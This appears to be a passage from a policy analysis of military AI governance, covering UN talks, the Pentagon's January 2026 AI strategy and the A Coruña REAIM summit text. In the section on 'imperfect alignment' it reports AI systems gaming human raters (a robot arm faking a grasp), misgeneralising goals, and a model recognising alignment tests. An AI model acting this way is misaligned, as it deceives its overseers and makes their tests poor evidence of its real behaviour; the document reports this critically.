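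Secretary-General António Guterres had already recommended, in his report of June 2025, that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process to comprehensively tackle" military AI. Bruun and colleagues describe the exchanges as a possible step towards such a process. A Just Security article predicted that they would help lead to an open-ended working group, a UN body open to every member state. It also said the Assembly could adopt a legally binding text more easily than the Geneva expert group could.

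Some American allies also wanted to go further. In its paper, France asked for a dedicated process to establish "une gouvernance globale" of military AI and a framework applicable to all states. It suggested the First Committee as a suitable place for this. An American official who read the paper could reasonably conclude that a friendly government had declared "global governance" as its aim.

The details of the French proposal are much less alarming, and none of them resembles centralized control of another country's soldiers. In French, "globale" can mean comprehensive as well as worldwide. France wanted decisions by consensus and called the participation of the states that develop military AI an absolute necessity, which would have given the United States a veto. It wanted the talks to focus on applying existing humanitarian law and on voluntary principles that each state would implement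 itself. It also warned that accumulating new norms could hold back research, and wanted nothing to start before the Geneva group's mandate ran out in 2026.

France's view was not necessarily typical either. Guterres had received submissions from 31 member states, compared with 73 for his report on autonomous weapons the year before. Most of the states and observers that replied wanted more dialogue aimed at some kind of governance framework, but they were too few to show what the other 160 or so member states would accept.

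Two earlier UN processes suggest different outcomes for the series of resolutions on military AI. Austria's series on autonomous weapons began in 2023 with a request for states' views and a report, much as the military AI series did a year later. It then led to two days of consultations, but the 2025 resolution called for no new meeting. Just Security notes that the series never led to a separate process in the General Assembly.

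The other precedent is in the American statement. Just before turning to AI, the delegation joined the consensus on a resolution about the UN's working group on cyber security, whose talks were about to give way to a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. So informal talks at the UN can turn into a standing institution. But the United States had stayed in those talks. It dissociated itself from five paragraphs of the final report that it disliked, and insisted that the new forum not add "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget. The years of discussion had not put American cyber forces under the UN's control. The delegation did not explain why military AI needed different treatment.

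The prediction of further steps was therefore sound, but there was little evidence for the prediction of where they would end. Voting against also had serious drawbacks as a way to act on the fear, since it could not stop the meeting and gave up some influence over what came next. An abstention with the same explanation would have recorded the objection with less damage to relations with the Dutch and South Korean sponsors. The administration presumably wanted its opposition to be unmistakable.

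The explanation contains no reason to refuse a REAIM text. The delegation had welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN, and REAIM is outside the UN, as was the Political Declaration. The declaration would have been the obvious example, since the United States had written it and more than fifty other countries had endorsed it, but the delegation did not mention it. The third REAIM summit, which the organisers had postponed from September 2025, was three months away.

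## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, less than four weeks before the A Coruña summit, Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum on how the American armed forces should adopt AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, released it three days later, when Hegseth gave a speech on the subject. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation dated 9 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

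The strategy's aim is an "AI-first" force. Hegseth told the services to redesign each of their procedures as if today's AI had been available when it was first designed. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Speed was also a goal of earlier strategies. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted this as the third such strategy in four years, and noted that the Biden administration's 2023 version also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models.

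The memo's omissions are more unusual. Hegseth presented it as consistent with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, but left out the plan's advice to keep refining the Pentagon's frameworks for responsible AI. He also did not mention the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020, though American diplomats had cited them at the UN two months earlier as evidence that their country was the "gold standard".

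### The seven projects

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, and had to give its first demonstration to military users by early July 2026. Two of them, Swarm Forge and Agent Network, bear directly on the use of force. The other five are:

- Ender's Foundry, for faster combat simulations with AI;
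- Open Arsenal, for turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years";
- Project Grant, for deterrence through "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed deployments;
- GenAI.mil, which gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff;
- Enterprise Agents, for automating office work.

Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) asked companies for proposals in March. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) calls for swarms of at least four small drones, controlled by software that can command aircraft from several manufacturers. The swarms should complete whole missions autonomously, even where communications are poor. These missions include "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for locating a target, determining its exact position and attacking it.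 The CDAO wants each tested package of drones, software and tactics to be ready for military units in 90 days or less.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that the solicitation calls for "minimal operator intervention" but also "meaningful human command". The solicitation also calls for "in-field learning", which would allow changes during a mission to the types of object the software recognises and the confidence threshold for identifying them. The wording does not specify whether an operator or the software would make those changes.

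A swarm that finds and attacks targets by itself is an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09. Field experiments need no senior approval, so companies can demonstrate such a swarm without it. But the swarm would normally have to pass both senior reviews before troops could use it in operations, unless it qualified for an exemption or a waiver. The reviewing officials would have very little time to examine a weapon that may recognise different targets at the end of a mission than at the start.

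Agent Network uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The memo describes it as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Department of War announced the launch in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wants to embed the agents in systems such as Maven Smart System, its targeting software from Palantir.

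The Pentagon also states in the announcement that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, it is a decision support system and Directive 3000.09 does not apply. Its user is in a similar position to the officer with the software's target list, except that the list can now change every few seconds. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and human judgment in every targeting decision, but it set no minimum time for a commander to examine an option. The project is meant to shorten the time between a discovery and a response.

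Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but admitted that monitoring each one's performance is a major challenge.

In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had published nothing about the projects' status. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. The claim that nothing had been published goes too far, given the June announcement, although announcing a launch does not demonstrate that a project works.

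### Thirty days for new models, and a board that can waive rules

Hegseth told the CDAO to agree on a schedule with suppliers so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to meet the schedule becomes "a primary procurement criterion". He did not order every unit to adopt every new model.

The existing procedures are far slower. Before software can run on a government network, officials must certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. By then a company may have replaced its model several times. The Pentagon needs to know more than whether a model is secure, since a secure model can still misidentify targets. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent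 years building its testing procedures.

Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning internal Pentagon rules that Congress did not write into law. Most of the rules on AI fall into this category. For example, if an internal rule required three months of testing before analysts could use a new model on intercepted messages, the board could waive it at its next meeting. Hegseth wanted officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war".

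His list of areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" includes testing and certification. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, interprets this as calling testing itself an obstacle, and argues that the memo turns oversight into a "negotiable exception". The sentence could also mean that officials should remove whatever holds up testing, which would be much less controversial. The board's powers are consistent with both readings. As Tillipman pointed out, the memo mentions no safeguards to replace the rules that the board waives.

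Shyam Sankar of Palantir defended the board in a Hudson Institute essay, writing that it exists "to say 'No' to the bureaucracy". Palantir supplies Maven and works on Agent Network, so it benefits from faster purchases. But Kane and Chaudhry, who worry much more about safety, also thought many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. They object that a waiver cannot supply testers or computers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

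The board also concentrates a lot of power in one office. Hegseth made the under secretary for research and engineering the Pentagon's "single CTO", or chief technology officer, accountable for results, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The same official is one of three who must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, so either of the other two can still refuse.

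### The passage on "Responsible AI"

One paragraph of the strategy, under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefines a term that the Pentagon had used for years to describe its safeguards. The paragraph contains four instructions, on ideology in models, suppliers' restrictions, contracts and existing policy.

Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and that it must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion for purchases. Accuracy is hard to define for many military questions. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions (R Street Institute's *Tech leader*).

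The memo does not define "tuning" either. Engineers might adjust a recognition system because it misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others. This would make the system more accurate and follow the Pentagon's 2020 principle on unintended bias, but an official could object that the adjustment was ideological.

The instruction on suppliers has had larger consequences. AI companies usually have usage policies that forbid certain applications of their models. Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free from such constraints "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a company could no longer forbid, for example, the use of its model in a weapon that attacks people without a human confirming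 the target, since neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits such weapons.

Lawfare, a legal website, reads the instruction as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones. Under this reading, a model trained to refuse to help plan an attack would also fail the test.

A good democratic argument for the rule is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight. Kane and Chaudhry agree that leaving such decisions to companies is a problem. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation. But "lawful" is a low standard for a technology that often fails in unexpected ways. A supplier may forbid using its model to identify targets because it knows the model is bad at it, and the memo does not distinguish such a warning from a moral objection. Anthropic's refusal to give up two of its limits soon led to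 a dispute with the Pentagon.

The idea also spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a contract clause that would let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It pulled back from that licence in a revised proposal in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

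The memo's last instruction is for the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. Hegseth named no documents and set no deadline. The order could apply to the 2020 principles, the 2022 implementation pathway and the online toolkit that a Pentagon official had presented to foreign delegates in Maryland.

### Directive 3000.09 and the law of war

Directive 3000.09 stayed in force after the memo, including its testing rules and senior reviews. The memo mentions neither the directive nor the law of war, which a defence secretary has no power to repeal. Its phrase "any lawful use" implies that legal limits remain.

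Defense One also found no explicit repeal, but warned that commanders might be confused about whether the Pentagon still preferred "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's standard was in fact still "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the concern is reasonable, especially since the CDAO added a third phrase, "meaningful human command", when it invited proposals for Swarm Forge.

It is less clear whether the new board could waive parts of the directive. The directive is an internal rule, so it falls within the literal meaning of "non-statutory requirements". But it has its own waiver procedure, through the deputy secretary, and the memo does not explain how the board's waiver power relates to that procedure.

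### Is delay riskier than "imperfect alignment"?

In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth asked the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for whether a system pursues the goals people intended it to have. Elsewhere the memo uses it in the ordinary sense of one policy aligning with another, so he may only have meant that officials need not all agree before they act. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes the sentence in the technical sense.

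The best argument for the strategy is that China's armed forces want to build language models into their command and intelligence systems, and if the United States entered a war with worse software, its soldiers would die because of the delay. Delay can also kill people outside such a war. While a program that would have noticed an ambulance beside a radar waits a year for approval, the tired analyst who does the job makes mistakes too. Testing in an office will also miss faults that appear in the field, which is why Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years".

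Some people who take safety seriously accept much of this. CNAS calls the urgency of recent policy appropriate. Kahn, the Georgetown analyst who had praised the Political Declaration, said in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* that the Pentagon's access to these systems was "long overdue".

The best argument against the sentence is that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. Improving an unreliable system usually reduces its mistakes, but improving a misaligned one may make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watching through a camera rewarded a robot arm for grasping an object, and the arm learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses that always had a coin at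 the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. Targeting software could similarly learn to recognise something that happened to accompany enemy vehicles in its training data, instead of the vehicles themselves, and it would pass every test that used similar data.

Some models also detect when someone is testing them. In certain alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. Its good behaviour in those tests was therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in use.

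Failures in the field can also deprive the military of the speed it wanted. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they do not trust. They also describe the opposite danger, that operators trust a system too much. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew while in a largely automatic mode that had led operators to trust them unconditionally. In tests in 2024, Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. AI has improved greatly since, so the gap may have closed, but no one outside the programme can check.

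The sentence is too general to be right for every use. For a program that summarises meeting notes, a month's delay probably does more harm than the occasional error. For software that proposes buildings to strike, an error can kill a family, and if every unit receives the same update within weeks, they may all make the same error at once. Steene and Jenks's principle, that testing should be stricter where failures would be worse, would let the Pentagon move quickly on the note-taking program and carefully on the targeting software. The argument from China does not hold for every use either, because an army gains little from fielding an unreliable system before its enemy does.

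### The memo beside the Political Declaration

The memo does not mention the Political Declaration, which American agencies were probably still under orders to follow. The table compares the memo with the seven measures most directly related to how a military oversees, tests and uses AI. "Silent" means that the memo neither supports nor works against the measure.

| Measure | What the memo contains | Verdict |
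|---|---|---|
| B. Steps to ensure lawful use | Assumes that uses will be lawful, but orders no legal reviews and does not mention civilians | Silent |
| C. Senior oversight of high-consequence AI | Monthly reports on the projects to the deputy secretary and an under secretary | Consistent |
| F. Development that defence staff can audit | Requires documentation for connecting systems, but not for auditing how engineers built a model | Silent |
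| G. Training for users | Gives AI to three million staff without mentioning training in its limits | Silent |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | Encourages open-ended experiments with general-purpose models | In tension |
| I. Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | A 30-day target for new models, and a board that can waive testing rules | In tension |
| J. Safeguards against failure | Accepts "imperfect alignment", and so a greater risk of unintended behaviour | In tension |

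The memo is consistent with measure C only in a narrow sense. It requires senior officials to watch the projects closely but directs their attention to speed. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* went further and complained that the Pentagon would measure success by the rate of adoption rather than by performance. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though not for measures of error rates or civilian harm.

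The strategy's omissions do not break a commitment, and other Pentagon rules cover some of what it leaves out. Steene and Jenks point to a separate directive on the law of war, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews and training for weapons with autonomous functions. Systems like Agent Network fall outside Directive 3000.09, so fewer safeguards apply to them.

The memo could be defended even under the measures that are in tension with it. Measure I calls for testing that is "appropriate" as well as rigorous, and an official could argue that 30 days is appropriate for an office chatbot. That would be harder to argue for Swarm Forge's in-field learning, since the measure specifically calls for states to check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. The clearest conflict is with measure H, which does not contain the word "appropriate". A model that anyone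 in the Pentagon may use for anything has no well-defined use, unless each unit defines one when it builds on the model.

### The two national strategies

The administration published two broader strategies in the same winter. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November, lists AI and autonomous systems among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power" and calls for research to preserve the American advantage, but it contains no principles for using these technologies. It also calls for American standards in AI to "drive the world forward" and opposes the "sovereignty-sapping incursions of the most intrusive transnational organizations".

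The document's section on Asia refers to the "so-called 'rules-based international order.'" It criticizes earlier governments for expecting trade to draw China into this order, and says China instead used its new wealth for its own advantage.

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) is blunter. In a covering memorandum of 23 January, twelve days before the A Coruña summit, Hegseth accused previous administrations of wasting American lives and resources on nation-building and on "self-congratulatory pledges to uphold cloud-castle abstractions like the rules-based international order". His main targets were long wars and allies who spend too little on defence, and he did not mention rules on weapons or AI. The strategy also repeats the slogan about utopian idealism and realism from his AI memo.

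The defence strategy does not discuss autonomous weapons. It mentions AI once, as a technology for expanding weapons production. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security described this as "for factories, not warfighting" in DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026). She contrasted it with the strategies of 2018 and 2022, which treated new technology as the basis of American military power. The Pentagon had probably not lost interest in AI, since its AI memo was only two weeks older.

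The same strategy also seeks a wider range of contacts with the Chinese military, to support strategic stability and prevent clashes from escalating.

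## The A Coruña summit and its text, February 2026

The organisers postponed the third REAIM summit from September 2025 to February 2026. Spain announced the new dates on 4 December, three days after the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 over American opposition. *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) described the aim as "realistic, concrete and progressive measures" to put the principles from The Hague and Seoul into effect. RSIS suggests that governments lost some momentum during the delay. This is less likely to be true of the United States, whose position had already shifted by September 2025.

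### Who came and what they discussed

The Spanish foreign ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 registered participants and over 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations". *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), published in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, reports over 1,000 people and about 85 delegations. Reuters reported that 85 countries attended. If some of the delegations represented international organisations, the number of states was a little lower than 85, and the usual figure of "35 out of 85" slightly understates the share of states that endorsed the text. Russia did not attend.

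Bad weather disrupted the ceremonies. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, missed the opening. The foreign minister missed the closing session, so a senior official, Alberto Ucelay, led it. He asked for the summit's conclusions to inform debates at the UN, where the American delegation had just rejected any UN role in governing AI.

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)* lists an opening plenary on artificial general intelligence, AI agents and human control, followed by sessions on military uses from weapons to demining. One session was about how REAIM fits with other efforts. The hosts still listed the Political Declaration among them, though its meetings had stopped about a year earlier.

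Officials from two governments that endorsed the text publicly disagreed about human control. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, thought the rule that a human must trigger each weapon was outdated because it no longer holds even for conventional weapons. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported his remarks for the German technology site heise. Teodoro López Calderón, the head of the Spanish armed forces, called a "human in the loop" a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for his forces.

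Some speakers at the summit shared the Pentagon's concern with speed. Panellists in the opening plenary recommended shortening military procurement so that armed forces could keep pace with AI, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). The article criticises the idea, arguing that procurement takes time partly because officials have to check that a system is safe and fit for service.

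### The American part in the talks

The American presence in Seoul had been prominent. Bonnie Jenkins led the delegation, and Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke in a plenary session, as a photograph published by GZERO Media shows. Both the American and the Chinese delegations were "substantially smaller" in A Coruña, according to Horowitz and Kahn, who give no numbers. The hosts had set a general format of "1 + 2", presumably a head of delegation and two others, so size alone is weak evidence of a lack of interest. But Just Security had predicted before the summit that the United States would not lead the discussions as it had at the first two summits.

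Neither Reuters nor the Spanish ministries named the head of the American delegation or described what it did in the talks. It is therefore unclear whether the Americans asked for changes to the draft and failed to get them, or arrived with instructions not to endorse any text. The wording of Pathways to Action would do much to explain the refusal in the first case but very little in the second.

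Ministers can't have had much time to rewrite the text on the second day, when the programme reserved half an hour for the final statement. Most of the preparation probably happened earlier, partly in regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) designed and ran in 2025. The institute also advised the Spanish hosts, as it had the Dutch and South Korean hosts before them, according to UNIDIR (2026).

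### From 35 endorsements to 45

The figure of 35 endorsements, which many commentaries repeat, is from the last day of the summit. More governments joined afterwards:

- On 5 February, 35 states endorsed the text, according to Reuters.
- By 26 February the number was 40, according to RSIS.
- In July the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* had 45 names.
- On 18 November the same list still had 45.

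Just Security gives 39, which is between the first two figures. The latest total is about three-quarters of the 61 states that supported the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, and lower than the number that endorsed the Political Declaration.

The United States is one of eight NATO members, out of 32, missing from the Spanish list. The others are Montenegro, North Macedonia and five European Union members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. No other EU member is missing. North Macedonia is not on the list even though its defence minister came to A Coruña and met Robles there.

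Four of the missing allies border Russia and may have been especially reluctant to limit their own forces or to differ from Washington. Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, and Ukraine, which is at war with it, nevertheless endorsed the text. Reuters reported, without naming countries, that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Just Security found no official statement by any state about its decision.

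About two-thirds of the endorsing states are European. Four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). Robles met the defence ministers of Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya and Mauritania at the summit, but of these countries only Kenya endorsed the declaration. Israel and India did not endorse it. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, all of which have nuclear weapons, did. Norway and the Philippines also endorsed it; their absence from the Political Declaration had worried Depp in 2024.

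### The report behind the text

The drafters could draw on *Responsible by Design*, a much longer document that the Global Commission on REAIM published in September 2025. The Dutch government launched the commission, a group of experts, at the summit in The Hague, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) runs its secretariat. Five commissioners presented the report in A Coruña, according to HCSS (2026).

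RSIS compared the Commission's report with the summit's text, Pathways to Action, and found that the text generally reflects the Commission's three guiding principles. These are that international law applies to military AI, that designers and testers should work systematically throughout a system's life, and that the people involved need enough information to make real decisions. But the text includes only two of the Commission's five core recommendations: to base military AI on ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility.

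The three missing recommendations are a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS suggests that states were wary of the resources that new international platforms need. All three require states to work together, whereas a government can carry out the remaining two on its own.

The Commission also favoured databases of the risks and side effects of military AI systems. Ermert reports that there was hope at the summit that states might agree on a shared incident database. Pathways to Action includes incident reporting but no international database for the reports.

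### What Pathways to Action contains

The text REAIM published has 28 numbered paragraphs, made up of a seven-paragraph preamble and 21 recommendations. Reuters wrote of "20 principles", a number that fits the Blueprint better.

The preamble lists benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians better, and risks such as miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. The endorsing states also "note" the work of the Geneva expert group and both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, including the one the United States voted against. They do not mention the Political Declaration, although the Blueprint had listed it as a complementary effort.

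At the end of the preamble, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow the recommendations. The stakeholders include companies, universities and campaign groups as well as the states themselves. The word "commit", which begins three of the Blueprint's points, does not appear in the new text. The content is more prescriptive than the Blueprint's, as Just Security says, but the form is if anything looser.

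#### Law and general practice

The first group of recommendations, paragraphs 8 to 12, begins with compliance with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, throughout the life cycle of military AI. Developers should design for responsible use from the earliest planning. States and individuals remain accountable for failing to act as well as for their actions. This could cover an official who ignored reports that a system was misidentifying vehicles.

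Paragraph 11 is about assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is reliable and secure. It warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) and "even" superintelligence, which would far surpass people at those tasks. The paragraph recommends only anticipating such advances and gives no instructions for a military that already has a system it cannot adequately test.

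Under paragraph 12, decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate kind and degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the system, the risks and benefits, and the people, including their training and fatigue. Both the Dutch and the Spanish official could accept this, since it leaves each state to decide whether a human must trigger each weapon. Just Security gives Israel's operations in Gaza as an example of what can go wrong. Israeli forces used decision support systems to identify targets faster, and a UN special rapporteur reported that human oversight was limited.

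#### National practice

Paragraphs 13 to 21 are the most practical part of the text. States and their armed forces should:

- involve the relevant staff in development and testing, and give operators a structured period of training before they use a system in operations;
- consider assessing the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessments regularly;
- promote robust testing, and link each system to the uses for which engineers have tested it;
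- conduct legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI, consistent with existing obligations;
- protect data against theft and manipulation, including by terrorist groups;
- keep audit trails, with procedures for reporting incidents and recording lessons;
- set procedures that ensure accountability, including in the design of the systems and their screens;
- encourage clear chains of command, and consider measures such as digital forensics and reviews after an operation;
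- encourage the appointment of a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work across government.

The text uses "conduct" for legal reviews and "maintain" for audit trails, but only the weaker "consider" for risk assessments. That is odd for a document about implementation, because a risk assessment might show how often a system fails in fog, which a legal review cannot do.

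#### International practice and industry

Paragraphs 22 to 24 recommend voluntary confidence-building measures, which reduce the chance of states misreading one another. These include joint exercises, visits to research centres, arrangements for communicating in a crisis, and sharing national policies and methods of legal review. For instance, if a software failure sent an armed drone across a border, officers on both sides could use an agreed channel to establish that it was not an attack. Governments would share information only "where consistent with national security".

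Such measures are most useful between rivals, which limits their value among the states that endorsed the text. France and Germany hardly need a crisis line to avoid war with each other, while the United States, China and Russia, which need one more, did not endorse the text.

Under the last four paragraphs, which cover companies and researchers, governments should make their own industries aware of the REAIM principles and support research on why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Companies should deal early with problems in how people and machines interact. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a separate set of voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the collaborators.

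### Beside the Political Declaration and the Blueprint

The table compares the text with AGORA's copy of the November 2023 version of the Political Declaration and with REAIM's Blueprint for Action.

| Subject | Political Declaration, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | One example of an appropriate step | Encourages effective procedures | Conduct reviews, consistent with existing obligations |
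| Human rights law | Not named | Named, "as applicable" | Named, "as required" throughout the life cycle |
| Training | Users and approvers understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias | A subject for further talks | A structured period of training before operational use |
| Testing | Rigorous, within well-defined uses and across the life cycle | A subject for further talks | Robust, proportionate to risks and benefits, linked to defined uses |
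| Chain of command | A responsible human chain of command and control | Humans accountable, but no chain of command | Clear chains of command and control |
| Human role | Informed judgments by users | "Human judgement and control over the use of force" | Appropriate involvement; software supports human judgement |
| Records | The state's own defence staff can audit development | Staff can understand and trace outputs | Audit trails and incident reporting |
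| Oversight | Senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | A subject for further talks | A national focal point |
| Switching a system off | One example of a safeguard | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Confidence-building | Endorsing states hold talks and release information | Encouraged, without details | Exercises, visits, information, crisis communication |
| General AI or superintelligence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Anticipate advances |
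| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control and involvement | Not mentioned |

Pathways to Action overlaps heavily with the Political Declaration. Both include legal review, training, testing and a responsible chain of command. Pathways to Action also links a system to its defined uses, which resembles measure H of the declaration, a measure with no equivalent in the Blueprint. Its wording on the human role is also closer to the American position than the Blueprint's was. The Spanish foreign ministry's closing statement emphasised human control "at all times", but Pathways to Action does not contain the phrase "human control". It uses the word "judgement" and describes the level of human involvement as "appropriate", a flexible word that also appears in the Pentagon's own standard.

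In these respects, the United States declined to endorse a text that was closer to its own declaration than the one it had endorsed 17 months earlier. The American declaration is still stricter in places. Unlike Pathways to Action, it calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence AI, and for checks that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features.

The A Coruña declaration refers to human rights law, as the Blueprint already did. This difference from the Political Declaration could matter because human rights law, unlike most of humanitarian law, also applies in peacetime. For example, a company might collect pictures of people at a border crossing to train a surveillance system years before any war. The phrase "as required" leaves states free to disagree about what human rights law demands in such a case.

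Audit trails, incident reports and the focal point go further than the earlier texts because an inspector could check whether they exist. A government can call any level of care "appropriate", but it either has a record of which software version its officers used on a given night or it doesn't. However, the text gives no outsider the right to see that record.

### What the text leaves out

Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, and so omits the Blueprint's sentence on human control over their use. In A Coruña, Denise Garcia, a member of the Global Commission, called for an international ban on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

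RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This is plausible as a general rule, but it doesn't fully explain the change since Seoul, where the United States accepted the sentence. The drafters may also have hoped to make the text easier for China to endorse, since Just Security had attributed China's refusal in Seoul mainly to that sentence. China did not endorse the 2026 text either. Because that text contains no nuclear commitment, an objection to one cannot explain the American decision.

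The text also drops the Blueprint's calls to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring military AI. It contains no separate rules for autonomous weapon systems, which fall under its general recommendations on law, testing and accountability. It mentions these systems directly only when it refers to the Geneva group's work. A state could endorse Pathways to Action and still field a weapon that chooses human targets by itself, provided it considered the weapon lawful. Like the Political Declaration, the text sets no maximum error rates for systems.

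### A targeting tool under the text

Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the Pentagon uses for targeting, illustrates what the recommendations would mean in practice. NATO uses a version of it. Both Ermert and Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, a comment for a Japanese research institute, mention it as an example of military AI already in service. A NATO member on the Spanish list might give the software to a brigade to find enemy artillery in drone and satellite images.

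Before deployment, the army would define the software's intended use and test it for that use. If the tests covered guns in open country, the brigade would need new tests before using the software to pick out buildings in a town. The intelligence officers who will work with the software would help test it and then practise with it before any real operation. The army would also consider the risk to civilians. It would protect the image data, because an enemy who tampered with it might make the software miss real guns or detect guns that aren't there. A representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre warned the summit about this kind of "poisoning".

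The legal review, one of the text's firmest recommendations, is less certain to apply to software that only proposes targets. Paragraph 16 covers "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", and a government could argue that such software is none of these. Another government might decide that the software is part of its method of attack and review it. The text leaves the answer to each state's reading of its existing obligations.

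If the software marks a barn as a hidden gun position near the end of a night shift, the officer should treat the proposal as advice. The text lists fatigue among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate, so the brigade should have considered whether a tired officer who receives twenty proposals an hour is still judging any of them. It might limit the number of proposals or require a second officer to check them. The screen could also show the image's age and a confidence score for the identification. The text suggests attention to screen design but does not prescribe any of these precautions or a minimum time for the officer's decision.

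If the barn turns out to have sheltered a family, investigators should be able to find out which images the software used, what it displayed and who approved the strike. A clear chain of command would let them determine whether the mistake was made by the officer, by a commander who demanded too many strikes, or by an official who accepted the software without proper tests. Other units should learn of the fault from an incident report before they repeat it. The army would not have to publish the report or share it with the other endorsing states.

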